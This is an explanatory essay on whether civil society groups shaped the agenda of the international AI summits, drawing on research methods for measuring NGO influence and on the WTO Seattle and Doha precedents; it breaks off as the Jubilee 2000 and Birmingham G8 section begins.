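# Civil society pressure and the agenda of the international AI summits

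## The AI summits and the groups that have tried to influence them

At the international AI summits, governments discuss artificial intelligence with one another and with the companies that build it. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Every summit so far has produced a non-binding declaration that governments endorse.

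Civil society groups have tried to influence the AI summits from the start. These are organisations that are neither government nor business, such as unions, rights groups, charities, think tanks and campaigns, though official lists often include universities too. Some have protested outside the summits, some have joined the preparatory work, and some have told the press that they were shut out. Over the same years, the summits' agenda (the subjects they take up, as shown in their titles, stated objectives, programmes and declarations) changed a great deal. It is hard to tell whether the groups had much to do with that change.

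### Five summits

Britain held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The summit focused on severe harms, such as AI helping with biological or cyber attacks, or people losing control of an AI system. The hosts capped attendance at 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

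The second day's session was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with industry leaders from ten AI companies and divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list omits China and most of the other governments that had endorsed the declaration the day before.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in Seoul on the second. Each group issued its own text, so counts of Seoul's endorsers differ. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, the same governments that took part in the second day at Bletchley. Twenty-seven countries and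 the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Compared with Bletchley, the ministers' list lacks Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand. CSIS gives Seoul 11 signatories, which is correct for the leaders' text but greatly understates participation in the summit. Seoul also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, voluntarily promised to adopt safety frameworks for their most powerful models.

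France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, by CSIS's count, and included an announcement of more than €109 billion in investment commitments for France. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI for public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The main product was a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, and the French presidency's version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the same 60. CSIS gives the total as 61. The United States declined to sign, as did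 the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series.

India's AI Impact Summit ran in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, gives the attendance as 600,000 recorded participants. This was the first summit in the series open to people without an invitation, so the figure is hardly comparable with the hundred people at Bletchley. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

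IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations had joined the declaration by 21 February and 91 by 24 February, after the addition of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, made up of 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Its list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the two counts.

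The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and names Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as the government's delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

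| Summit | Dates | Host | Approximate size | Main product | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 100 people | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement; companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
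| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Over 1,000 people | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | 600,000 recorded participants | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February; 91 by 24 February |
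| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

### How a summit text comes about

The AI summit series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo published shortly before the Paris summit, describes an improvised arrangement. Countries choose the next host without a fixed procedure, and the host then decides whom to invite and which subjects come first. Velasco and colleagues see some benefit in this, because a president or prime minister who can shape the event will put effort into it. They also warn that a host who sets the agenda alone may serve mainly its own national interest.

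Campaigners have only one government to persuade at a time, but each summit has a different host, with its own officials and reasons for hosting. A union that spent 2023 getting to know civil servants in London had to start over in Paris.

Officials do most of the drafting before the summit begins. Many of them are "sherpas", the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government. Papers from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, show how early the wording is settled. For Paris, the member states voted by written procedure on whether the European Commission should endorse the statement on the Union's behalf. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the vote opened on 5 February, was extended twice, and closed at 19:09 on 6 February with every delegation in favour. The summit opened on 10 February. The Council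 circulated the text again on 7 February, with a small change to the title, as a statement "to be adopted" in Paris, in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In a note to the Council's minutes, Italy expressed a reservation about one initiative, a platform for public-interest AI, because it had seen too few details.

The New Delhi summit followed the same pattern. On 10 February 2026, six days before it opened, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent member states a "revised" draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version differs from this draft in spelling, grammar and punctuation, and in the list of endorsers, which was blank in the draft. Fortune reported that people expected the declaration on the Friday of the summit but that it came out late on Saturday. The delay did not change the substance of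 the text.

A march on the opening day comes too late to change the wording of a declaration that officials finished the week before, though it might still affect whether a government signs. The EU papers cover only two summits and start late in the process. The New Delhi draft was already a revision, and the papers do not show who had asked for what in earlier versions. Any evidence that a civil society group got a sentence into one of these texts would date from those earlier weeks and months.

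The Council's notice on the Paris vote labels the statement a non-binding instrument (NBI). No parliament has to ratify such a text and no court can enforce it. A government can add its name months later, as New Zealand did, or disregard the text after signing. Velasco and colleagues think the summits matter anyway, and credit them with the companies' commitments in Seoul, national AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and an international scientific report on AI risk. They are not neutral, since people who had organised earlier summits contributed to their workshop. CSIS was gloomier after Paris, reporting that some European officials had told it they were thinking of asking for no more summits.

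### Two camps

The groups that lobby the summits fall roughly into two camps, and the difference between them is about which dangers deserve the meeting's time.

One camp worries about frontier risks, the severe harms that the most capable models could cause. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands the same year, wants governments to agree to an international halt in developing the most powerful models.

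The other camp worries about the harm that AI already in use can do through discrimination, surveillance, job loss and disinformation. It includes the Trades Union Congress, the federation to which most British unions belong, and the human rights organisation Amnesty International, which has campaigned against police use of facial recognition. It also includes the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of the large technology companies.

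In Britain, the dispute over which AI risks deserve attention is older than the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how warnings about catastrophic AI grew after about 2012 while Parliament and regulators stayed focused on bias and unfairness. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. The same committee proposed that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. So the idea of a British AI summit first came from people concerned with present harms. The summit took place four years later than proposed and focused on the safety of frontier models.

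Both camps have a decent argument. Those who want the summits to stay on frontier risks say that the OECD, the G7, the UN and others already deal with AI in general, and that no other forum is dedicated to the most capable systems. Velasco and colleagues, who argue this at length, add that a summit on everything will get stuck in wider disputes, such as the one over social media. Those who want the summits to address present harms reply that automated decisions already deprive people of jobs, benefits and sometimes their liberty, and that talking about future dangers lets governments put off regulating the companies selling systems today.

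The dispute over what the summits should discuss is also about who should attend. Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks. The core track, on advanced AI, would bring together leading AI countries and the major AI companies, with the companies perhaps as observers. A second track, on AI in the public interest, would include "a more diverse range of voices". A union could fairly conclude from this plan that it belonged in the second track. The memo's 30 authors include staff of Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute and the French Center for AI Safety.

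Many organisations work on both the current harms of AI and the risks from more advanced systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, studies facial recognition and public services as well as the regulation of the most powerful models. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open declaration from September 2025, calls for governments to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI outright, and its suggested bans include mass surveillance and the design of biological weapons. The French Center for AI Safety was one of its organisers.

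### Three routes of pressure

Outside protest is pressure from people who are not in the meeting, through marches, open letters, counter-summits and press campaigns. At the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign the statement, which it found vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. This was a sensible target because the wording was settled, but governments outside the EU could still change their decision on signing.

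Accredited participation means taking part with official permission. The UN climate talks admit observers under standing rules, whereas the AI summits have mostly relied on the host's invitation. Permission to take part in consultations is different from a seat beside the officials who negotiate the declaration. France, for example, drew more than 800 people, some from non-governmental organisations, into contact groups that met from the summer of 2024. In April 2026, at the Swiss government's request, the nonprofit ICT4Peace (2026) ran a workshop of 40 people in Zurich on what the Geneva summit might achieve.

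Exclusion means that a group cannot get into the summit, or into the sessions where governments make decisions. It becomes a form of pressure when the group publicises it and embarrasses the host. Alanoca and Okolo relay a complaint about the New Delhi summit from Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. She said that the summit welcomed a wide public, but that civil society organisations remained outside the main discussions, which the heads of the big technology companies attended. Groups are sometimes excluded because they lack travel money or visas. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, reports in *Collective Stewardship* that organisations from poorer countries most often asked for travel funding and help with visas for Geneva.

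One organisation can try to influence the summits in several ways at once. A Future of Life Institute staff member co-wrote the Velasco memo, which advised the governments running the summits. Within weeks, the institute was urging those governments to withhold their signatures.

The groups' influence is much harder to establish than their activity. Influence means a change in an agenda, a government's position or a text that would not have happened without the group's action. The summits' emphasis went from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, and CSIS describes groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley as extremely disappointed by Paris. But this shift may not mean that the present-harms camp won the argument. Alanoca and Okolo, who share many of that camp's concerns, think solidarity and societal impact were never central to the summits and have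 now dropped out almost entirely. They place both the ethics groups and the safety groups on the fringe in New Delhi. If civil society pressure changed the agenda, it is not obvious whose pressure it was. The hosts may instead have changed it for their own reasons, and would have done so without any outside pressure.

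## How researchers tell influence from mere presence

Political scientists had to distinguish influence from presence long before the AI summits, in studies of environmental treaties, trade deals and the United Nations. Growing numbers of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) were attending these negotiations, and their presence was easily mistaken for influence. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who study environmental groups in the climate talks, complain that other researchers often confused influence with access, activities or resources, though a group can have all three without changing the agreement.

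Getting what it asked for is also weak evidence that a group had influence. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, point out that an outcome may match a group's wishes even if the group did nothing to bring it about. Conversely, a group that wins none of its demands may have stopped its opponents from winning theirs. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so every method in the field has to estimate it.

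### Signs of influence

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink sorted the effects of cross-border campaign networks into five stages. Campaigners may first draw attention to something governments had not treated as a problem and get it onto the agenda. They may then change what governments say, for instance by getting them to sign a declaration. The later stages are changes in procedure (such as regular consultations with NGOs), in policy, and finally in what governments actually do. The stages can overlap, but the early ones make the later ones easier. Once a government has endorsed a principle in public, campaigners can point out its hypocrisy if it ignores that principle.

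A non-binding summit declaration belongs to the second stage. A union that gets a sentence into a declaration can quote it to ministers, but it has not yet protected any jobs.

Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, examined how to judge influence on one set of talks. They say NGOs have influence when they deliberately pass on information that changes how negotiators behave. In *NGO Diplomacy*, Betsill and Corell (2007) use five indicators of influence, three for the negotiating process and two for the final text.

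| Indicator | What the researcher asks | What might count at an AI summit |
|---|---|---|
| Issue framing | Did NGOs change how governments understood the problem? | Ministers begin to discuss job loss as a matter of workers' rights as well as skills |
| Agenda-setting | Did NGOs bring the subject to the meeting? | The host adds a session on work after unions ask for one |
| Positions of key actors | Did an important government change its mind because of NGOs? | A government that opposed a sentence on jobs accepts it |
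| Procedural terms of the final text | Did NGOs win a role in later decisions? | The declaration promises unions a part in the next summit |
| Substantive terms of the final text | Did NGOs get governments to promise what they wanted? | The declaration contains a commitment on retraining |

Betsill and Corell then grade influence as low if NGOs took part without visible effect, moderate if they shaped the process but not the outcome, and high if they had some success in shaping both. The grades are rough, and researchers can disagree about where to put the same case, but grading requires evidence of specific effects rather than a general impression that a group was important.

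### Following a demand step by step

Researchers usually rely on process tracing to link a change to its cause. INTRAC's *Process Tracing* (2017), a short guide from an organisation that supports civil society groups, describes a method that uses formal tests to judge how strongly the evidence ties a possible cause to a change. The method also involves testing other explanations of the same change.

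Some evidence serves as a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain possible. If a campaign began after officials had settled the text, it did not cause the text. If it began earlier, it could have influenced the text, but the timing alone does not show that it did. Other evidence is a smoking gun, which strongly supports an explanation. For example, an email in which an official forwards a group's wording to the drafters is hard to explain unless the group had some effect. The lack of such an email proves little, because officials also discuss drafts by phone.

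In the counterfactual test, researchers ask whether the change would have happened anyway. Lyall, who writes about civil wars, recommends building process tracing around counterfactual observations, comparable cases where the suspected cause was absent. For summits, that could be a declaration from a similar meeting where nobody campaigned on the subject. Betsill and Corell worry particularly about over-determination, where several causes were each strong enough to produce the result. They ask researchers to combine different kinds of data, sources and methods so that a finding does not rest on one participant's memory.

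### An invented case: one sentence on jobs

Suppose a government hosts a two-day AI summit. On the opening day, several thousand union members march past the venue to demand protection for workers. The next evening, the host publishes a declaration that promises to help people retrain if AI changes their jobs. The previous year's declaration did not mention jobs. The unions tell their members that the march worked.

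A researcher would begin with the drafts. If a draft of 20 May already contains the sentence on jobs, the later march cannot be the reason it was added. The unions may still have influenced the text earlier. If they sent the host a written proposal on 2 April, and a draft of 15 April contains nothing on jobs, the proposal came before the change and remains a possible cause.

The proposal also had to reach the people writing the text. For example, a labour ministry official might have met the unions on 24 April and emailed a suggested sentence to the host's sherpa five days later. If the email copies an unusual phrase from the unions' paper, and that phrase appears in the May draft, the case for influence is strong. It is weak if the ministry thanked the unions for their letter and filed it without anyone on the drafting team seeing it, even if the march was large.

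The researcher would then consider other explanations for the sentence. The host's party might have promised a retraining fund at the last election. An association of technology companies might have asked for public money to train workers, because its members want customers who can use their products. Another government might have submitted the sentence, copied from an older international text. The researcher would look for delegations' comments on each draft and ask the drafters who proposed the words and who objected.

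Researchers also ask what would have happened without the unions' campaign. If the host's national AI strategy, published in February, already contained the same promise, the sentence would probably have appeared anyway, and the unions can claim credit for a few words at most. Their claim looks much stronger if the host had never mentioned retraining before April and similar summits without a union campaign produced nothing on jobs.

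The march could have had an effect that the unions never noticed. For example, a delegation might have asked on 9 June for the sentence to be removed, and the host might have refused because it expected a crowd outside the next morning. The protest would then have protected a sentence it had not put there, before the protest had even taken place. Betsill and Corell's definition, which requires a deliberate message, does not easily cover this case. But Sénit (2017), in *Taking Democracy to the Next Level?*, notes that Peter Newell, another scholar of NGOs, also counts tacit influence of this kind.

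Even a proven success may be modest. The unions in this story wanted employers to consult workers before bringing in AI, but they got help with retraining afterwards. They changed the substance of the text, and perhaps the host's position, but not the framing of job loss as something for workers to adapt to.

### Three studies of access

Dür and De Bièvre (2007), in *Inclusion without Influence?*, asked whether NGOs concerned with development, human rights and the environment had changed European Union trade policy. They surveyed NGOs and business groups and studied two cases in depth: EU policy on access to medicines in developing countries, and the negotiation of the Economic Partnership Agreements, the EU's trade deals with countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. They concluded that the NGOs had gained access to policymakers but had largely failed to shift outcomes in their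 favour.

Their explanation is that the NGOs lacked political resources. Trade policy spreads its costs and benefits thinly across the people such NGOs speak for, and the NGOs could neither hurt nor help a politician's chances of re-election or reappointment. By this reasoning, a union whose members fear for their jobs should do better than a group that speaks for the general public, though the two case studies do not test that. The EU has since set up more forums for civil society in trade policy. In *Participation of Civil Society in EU Trade Policy Making*, Drieghe, Orbie and colleagues (2022) still thought it unclear whether such forums make policy more inclusive, and devised an "inclusiveness ladder" to assess them.

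Tallberg and colleagues are more hopeful about access. They argue that officials need expertise and news of what affected people think, which NGOs collect and usually provide free of charge. In return, officials let NGOs closer to decisions. Both sides know that the information is slanted, but officials cannot check all of it, so some of the slant ends up in policy.

To test this, Tallberg and colleagues approached 900 NGOs between December 2011 and July 2012 and received 423 completed questionnaires. The NGOs worked with the central bodies of the UN, the UN Environment Programme, the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. Each rated its own impact on policy from 1 to 10. The team then used regression analysis to estimate how much the rating changes with one factor while the others stay fixed.

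At the UN, groups that very commonly supplied information rated their influence about 2.3 points higher than groups that supplied none. Groups with many opportunities for access rated theirs about 1.6 points higher than groups with none. Access was the only factor that mattered across all the organisations, and its effect was larger outside the central UN bodies, at 3.3 points in the Environment Programme and 3.6 in the regional organisations. Staff numbers made no reliable difference. Campaigning through the media, protests and events also made no reliable difference at the UN, and in the regional organisations the groups that did more of it rated themselves as slightly less influential. Tallberg and colleagues read this as a sign that groups go public when they can't get a hearing inside the organisation, which would mean that their lack of influence led to the campaigning.

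The weak point is that the same person reported a group's access and its influence. Someone who feels well treated by officials may well rate both high. Tallberg and colleagues checked for exaggeration by comparing NGOs that depend on membership fees, and so have members to impress, with NGOs that do not, and found no significant difference. But this comparison would not detect exaggeration if both kinds of NGO exaggerated equally. They also interviewed 19 diplomats and UN officials, who overwhelmingly attributed NGOs' influence to expertise and informal contacts. A French representative called a loud message "useless" if it could not feed into the diplomatic work. However, officials may prefer to believe that they are moved by arguments rather than loud campaigning.

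The findings of Tallberg and colleagues and of Dür and De Bièvre can both be true, although Tallberg and colleagues present theirs as a challenge. Their survey shows that NGOs with more access rate their own influence higher than NGOs with less access do. It does not show that these ratings are high in absolute terms, and 55 per cent of the NGOs at the UN rated their influence at 5 or lower. Dür and De Bièvre asked whether NGOs shifted outcomes at all. Tallberg and colleagues also count business associations as NGOs, and these may have what the campaigners in the trade study lacked.

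Rietig (2015) disagrees about public pressure, finding that campaigning NGOs at climate conferences had most influence when they mobilised the public together with the media, while lobbyists who remained outsiders at the venue usually had little. Much of the UN's work gets little public attention, and its officials do not face voters, whereas prime ministers at a televised climate conference do. An AI summit shares features of both settings, with private drafting and heads of government on camera.

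Sénit studied the talks that produced the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 aims that governments adopted in 2015. Civil society had several ways into these talks: morning hearings, a worldwide online survey, side events, and private meetings with negotiators. Sénit compared their effects using documents and 69 interviews, 42 with civil society representatives and 16 with government representatives. Sénit assessed influence using an adapted version of Betsill and Corell's indicators, and expected formal and open channels to work best.

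The hearings had very little effect. They took place before each day's negotiations, when governments were busy coordinating with their allies. A government representative explained that persuasion happens "when you take them for a coffee". Groups that came early also did better, because governments had not yet fixed their positions. One interviewee traced the goal on sustainable cities to papers that a coalition of campaigners supplied at the start. In *Leaving no one behind?* (2019), a journal article on the same research, Sénit calls the result a democracy–influence paradox, because the people who can meet negotiators repeatedly and informally are seldom the most representative.

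The Agenda 2030 goal on inequality is an example of this method. Civil society groups called for a separate goal in November 2013, and the first draft, in February 2014, included one. By May the chairs had merged it into other goals. Within 48 hours, 175 organisations signed a statement asking for its return, and it was restored. Sénit (2016), in *What influence does civil society have on the "Agenda 2030"?*, credits this partly to the statement and partly to governments that also wanted the goal, such as Brazil, Denmark and Norway. The groups had less influence on its content. They wanted governments to limit extreme wealth, but most governments continued to treat inequality as a matter of poverty. Sénit adds that the target on incomes allows inequality to keep growing until 2029.

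The goal on climate change illustrates why a late success doesn't necessarily show civil society's influence. Civil society wanted the goal, and it survived despite having almost no support among governments in March 2014. But the big shifts came in the last hours, and one participant attributed them to trades between countries over unrelated matters, such as a seat on the Security Council.

Sénit rated civil society's influence as moderate and found its clearest success in the rules for taking part in later talks. The same evidence might well have rated "high" on Betsill and Corell's original scale, because Sénit reserves that grade for cases with effects on every indicator. Sénit chose to study the inequality goal partly because it was controversial, which makes influence easier to spot. Most importantly, the chairs issued successive drafts, so outsiders could see a goal removed and later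 restored.

### Who tells the story

Most of the evidence on influence comes from people with an interest in the answer. Campaigners need to show members and donors that their money achieved something, so they tend to claim credit for any wording they welcome. Others, such as the business groups Tallberg and colleagues mention, may play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents.

Sikkink also argues, in a chapter of a 2018 book from the Colombian research organisation Dejusticia, that success in drawing public attention to a problem can make advocacy seem ineffective. Once people have learned to notice the problem, they see it everywhere and conclude that nothing has improved. Similarly, a group that gets jobs onto a summit's agenda for the first time may be the one most disappointed by the declaration.

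Unlike campaigners who feel shut out, hosts are tempted to overstate how open they were, usually by citing how many people took part. The UN's consultations on the development goals collected the views of about ten million people, and many observers praised the process as the most inclusive in UN history. A civil society participant told Sénit that the online survey was "fluff" because nobody tried to bring its results into the negotiations. Several governments did cite the survey, but to support goals they already favoured. An online vote before the UN's 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro drew 55,317 people from every member state, but about 76 per cent of them lived in the most developed countries, which had 17 per cent of the world's population.

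Successful demands are easier to trace than failed ones because they leave behind a sentence in the declaration, a press release and officials who remember the meeting. A group whose letter went unanswered may also have run out of money since, and about half of the NGOs that declined Tallberg and colleagues' telephone survey blamed a lack of resources. The best-known case studies add to this bias, since they tend to be about victories, such as the campaign to ban landmines. Working backwards from the finished declaration will therefore turn up mostly successful demands. It is better to list everything groups asked for before the summit and then trace what happened to each request.

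## Trade and G8 summits: protest outside closed meetings

Long before the AI summits, crowds protested outside meetings of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members negotiate binding trade rules, and the G8, an annual summit of eight large industrial countries. Both negotiated in private. Campaigners have claimed several of these meetings as victories. Official drafts, insiders' accounts and scholarly case studies now make it possible to check some of those claims.

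### Seattle, 1999

The WTO held its third ministerial conference in Seattle from 30 November to 3 December 1999. Delegates from 135 countries met to launch a new round of trade negotiations, and more than 50,000 people protested.

The protesters had no single demand. Over 1,000 NGOs had signed a petition, "Stop the WTO Round", which described the trading system as unfair and shaped by the interests of large multinational companies. The main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, took a more moderate position. In late October, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the unions, the White House persuaded the federation's president to support a new round if it included a working group on labour. Accredited NGOs could attend the conference but not the negotiations. The WTO's director-general, Mike Moore, spoke to NGOs at a symposium the day before the conference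 opened.

On the first day of the WTO conference in Seattle, activists blocked delegates' way to the opening ceremony and the organisers cancelled it, according to IATP's *Seattle Debacle*, an account from an American institute critical of the WTO. The UN secretary-general was among those who could not get in. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets. On the last day the chair suspended the conference with nothing agreed.

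The WTO's 1999 Seattle meeting is the best-known case of a summit that protest seemed to stop, but most close observers doubt that it did. Bayne's *Why Did Seattle Fail?* (2000) considers disruption by NGOs, the WTO's weakness as an organisation, and mistakes by governments, and blames governments most, especially the United States and the European Union. Rockwell, the WTO's spokesman in 1999, reports in *Seattle Debacle Presaged the End of the Road for Open Trade* (2024) that members put forward 802 proposals between August 1998 and November 1999 and approved none of them. They also left the WTO without a director-general for four months because they could not choose one. Crosscut's *Finding WTO significance beyond the protests* (2009) quotes Rockwell's view that the meeting "would have failed wherever it had been held".

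As a WTO official, Rockwell has an obvious reason to deny protesters the credit, but his account is hardly flattering to the WTO, and the disputes it describes all began before the street blockades.

One of those disputes was about farming. The United States and the EU failed to agree on a deal in which the EU would cut its support for farmers. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan used to reach a basic agreement first and then work out what they had to concede to everyone else.

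Developing countries no longer accepted that arrangement. A memo of 10 December 1999 published by JMCTI, a Japanese machinery trade body, describes four large working sessions open to every delegation. Alongside them, about 30 influential delegations met in what diplomats call the "green room", which left out more than 100 others. IISD compares the WTO to a club that admits dozens of new members but keeps them off its committees. Unlike the protesters in the street, the excluded governments could block an agreement, because the WTO decides by consensus.

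The protesters may have had a real effect on the issue of labour standards, though not the one they wanted. Developing countries feared that rich ones would use such standards as an excuse to shut out their goods. President Clinton proposed a WTO working group on trade and labour, and told a Seattle newspaper that he would ultimately favour sanctions against countries that broke labour standards in trade agreements. Thailand's commerce minister, Supachai Panitchpakdi, responded that such sanctions would be "highly detrimental" (PBS, 1999). *Seattle WTO talks fail* (1999), a report by Eurofound, an EU agency on working conditions, names labour standards as one of the main causes of dissent.

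The Economic Policy Institute argues that union and environmental activists had trapped Clinton and his trade negotiator, Charlene Barshefsky, who also chaired the conference. If so, the unions made agreement harder by influencing the host government. But Clinton had asked the WTO to do more on labour standards in Geneva in 1998, so the unions were pressing a president who was already sympathetic. The unions never got labour standards into WTO rules.

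Moon (2003), in *From Seattle to Doha*, gives the protests more weight, writing that they "contributed to" the collapse. That is plausible, since they took up time the conference could not spare, and some delegates from poorer countries may have felt bolder with a crowd outside. Establishing more than that would require finding a delegation that changed its position because of the protests. Later WTO conferences provide mixed evidence. The 2001 Doha conference succeeded with hardly any protesters nearby, but the 2003 Cancún conference collapsed over farming and new negotiating subjects even though police kept most protesters miles from the building.

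The WTO became more open after Seattle. In May 2002 its members decided that official documents would be public by default (WTO, 2002). A government could still restrict a document it submitted, but the restriction lapsed automatically after the relevant body first considered the document or 60 days after its circulation. The WTO also began holding public symposia in July 2001, and by 2006 it was calling them the Public Forum. Just over 100 NGOs attended the first ministerial conference in 1996, and almost 800 attended the fifth, in Cancún. The WTO accredited more than 1,000 for the Hong Kong conference in 2005.

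The Seattle protests probably sped up the WTO's opening to NGOs, but they did not start it. The WTO had admitted NGOs to its conferences since 1996. In May 1998, eighteen months before Seattle, the G8 leaders agreed in their communiqué, *The Birmingham Summit* (1998), to encourage "greater transparency in the WTO". The gains were also limited. Governments still negotiated without NGOs, and across seven ministerial conferences from 1996 to 2009, the range of interest groups attending did not become more diverse, with North American and European groups keeping a strong presence.

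### Doha, 2001

Two years later, health campaigners did get a WTO text close to what they wanted. They had campaigned on a single issue, and a large group of governments had taken it up.

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect patents, including patents on drugs. A government may issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone other than the patent holder make the product, but developing countries feared that doing so would bring legal action or trade pressure. *What the 2001 Doha Declaration Changed*, by KEI, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, describes the events that led to the declaration. NGOs met in Bielefeld, Germany, in 1996 to consider how TRIPS would affect the supply of medicines. In 1997 South Africa's parliament amended its medicines law, and in February 1998 a group of 42 drug companies and trade associations sued.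 That year African governments also began pressing the World Health Organization to put public health first when advising countries on trade rules.

By the time ministers met in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001, the demand had specific wording. Doctors Without Borders' *WTO drugs will majority prevail* (2001) is a joint press statement issued there on 11 November by eight groups, including Oxfam and Act Up Paris. It supported 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that insisted on a declaration that "nothing in the TRIPS Agreement shall prevent governments from taking measures" for public health. Three days later, after an all-night session, all 142 members adopted a declaration that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health", as Lewis reported at the time.

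The small difference in wording between the two versions matters to lawyers. "Nothing shall prevent" reads like a rule that overrides the rest of the agreement, while "does not and should not prevent" reads like an interpretation that leaves the agreement unchanged. *TRIPS deal* (2001), in the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury, made the same point within a week and called the campaigners' victory mostly symbolic. The drug companies' representatives in Doha were glum at first, but industry watchers soon concluded that the companies had lost little.

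Even so, the coalition got most of the sentence it wanted, against the wishes of countries with far more economic power. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a law journal article, credits developing countries with forming a coalition that held together to the end, so that the EU and the United States could not outmanoeuvre them. Odell (2009), in *Reframing the issue*, stresses that the coalition presented the dispute as a question of public health instead of property rights. Once people saw it that way, a government that defended strict patents seemed to be defending deaths from AIDS. NGOs did much of this reframing through the press in rich countries.

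The coalition could also stop the meeting. Rich countries badly wanted to launch a new trade round after Seattle, and Moore conceded that medicines were a potential deal-breaker, according to Frontline's *A compromise deal*. The EU offered a compromise in which companies would sell drugs more cheaply to poorer countries, but this would not have changed the wording of TRIPS or removed the fear of lawsuits.

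Some of the outcome owes more to luck than to the NGOs. In October 2001, after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the US health secretary publicly threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic used to treat it. Canada went further and briefly ordered generic copies. This made it awkward for either government to tell African countries the following month that patents must come first in an epidemic. Ministers were also anxious to show unity two months after the attacks of 11 September.

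The Doha Declaration did not solve the problem that a country with no drug factories gains little from the right to license production. Its sixth paragraph required WTO members to find a solution, and they agreed on one on 30 August 2003. Matthews's *WTO Decision on Implementation of Paragraph 6 of the Doha Declaration* examines the negotiations.

### Birmingham, 1998

The G8 began in 1975 as a meeting of six rich democracies. Canada joined the next year, making it the G7, and Russia joined in the 1990s. Its communiqués, like the AI summit declarations and unlike WTO agreements, are not binding.

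Jubilee 2000 was a campaign to cancel the debts that the poorest countries could not pay. Martin Dent, an academic at Keele University in England, had the idea in the early 1990s and took the name from the Book of Leviticus, which describes a year when people free slaves and return land. Christian Aid and other British charities joined, and the campaign formally started in April 1996. Its national branches eventually agreed to demand a one-off cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000, through a fair and transparent process.

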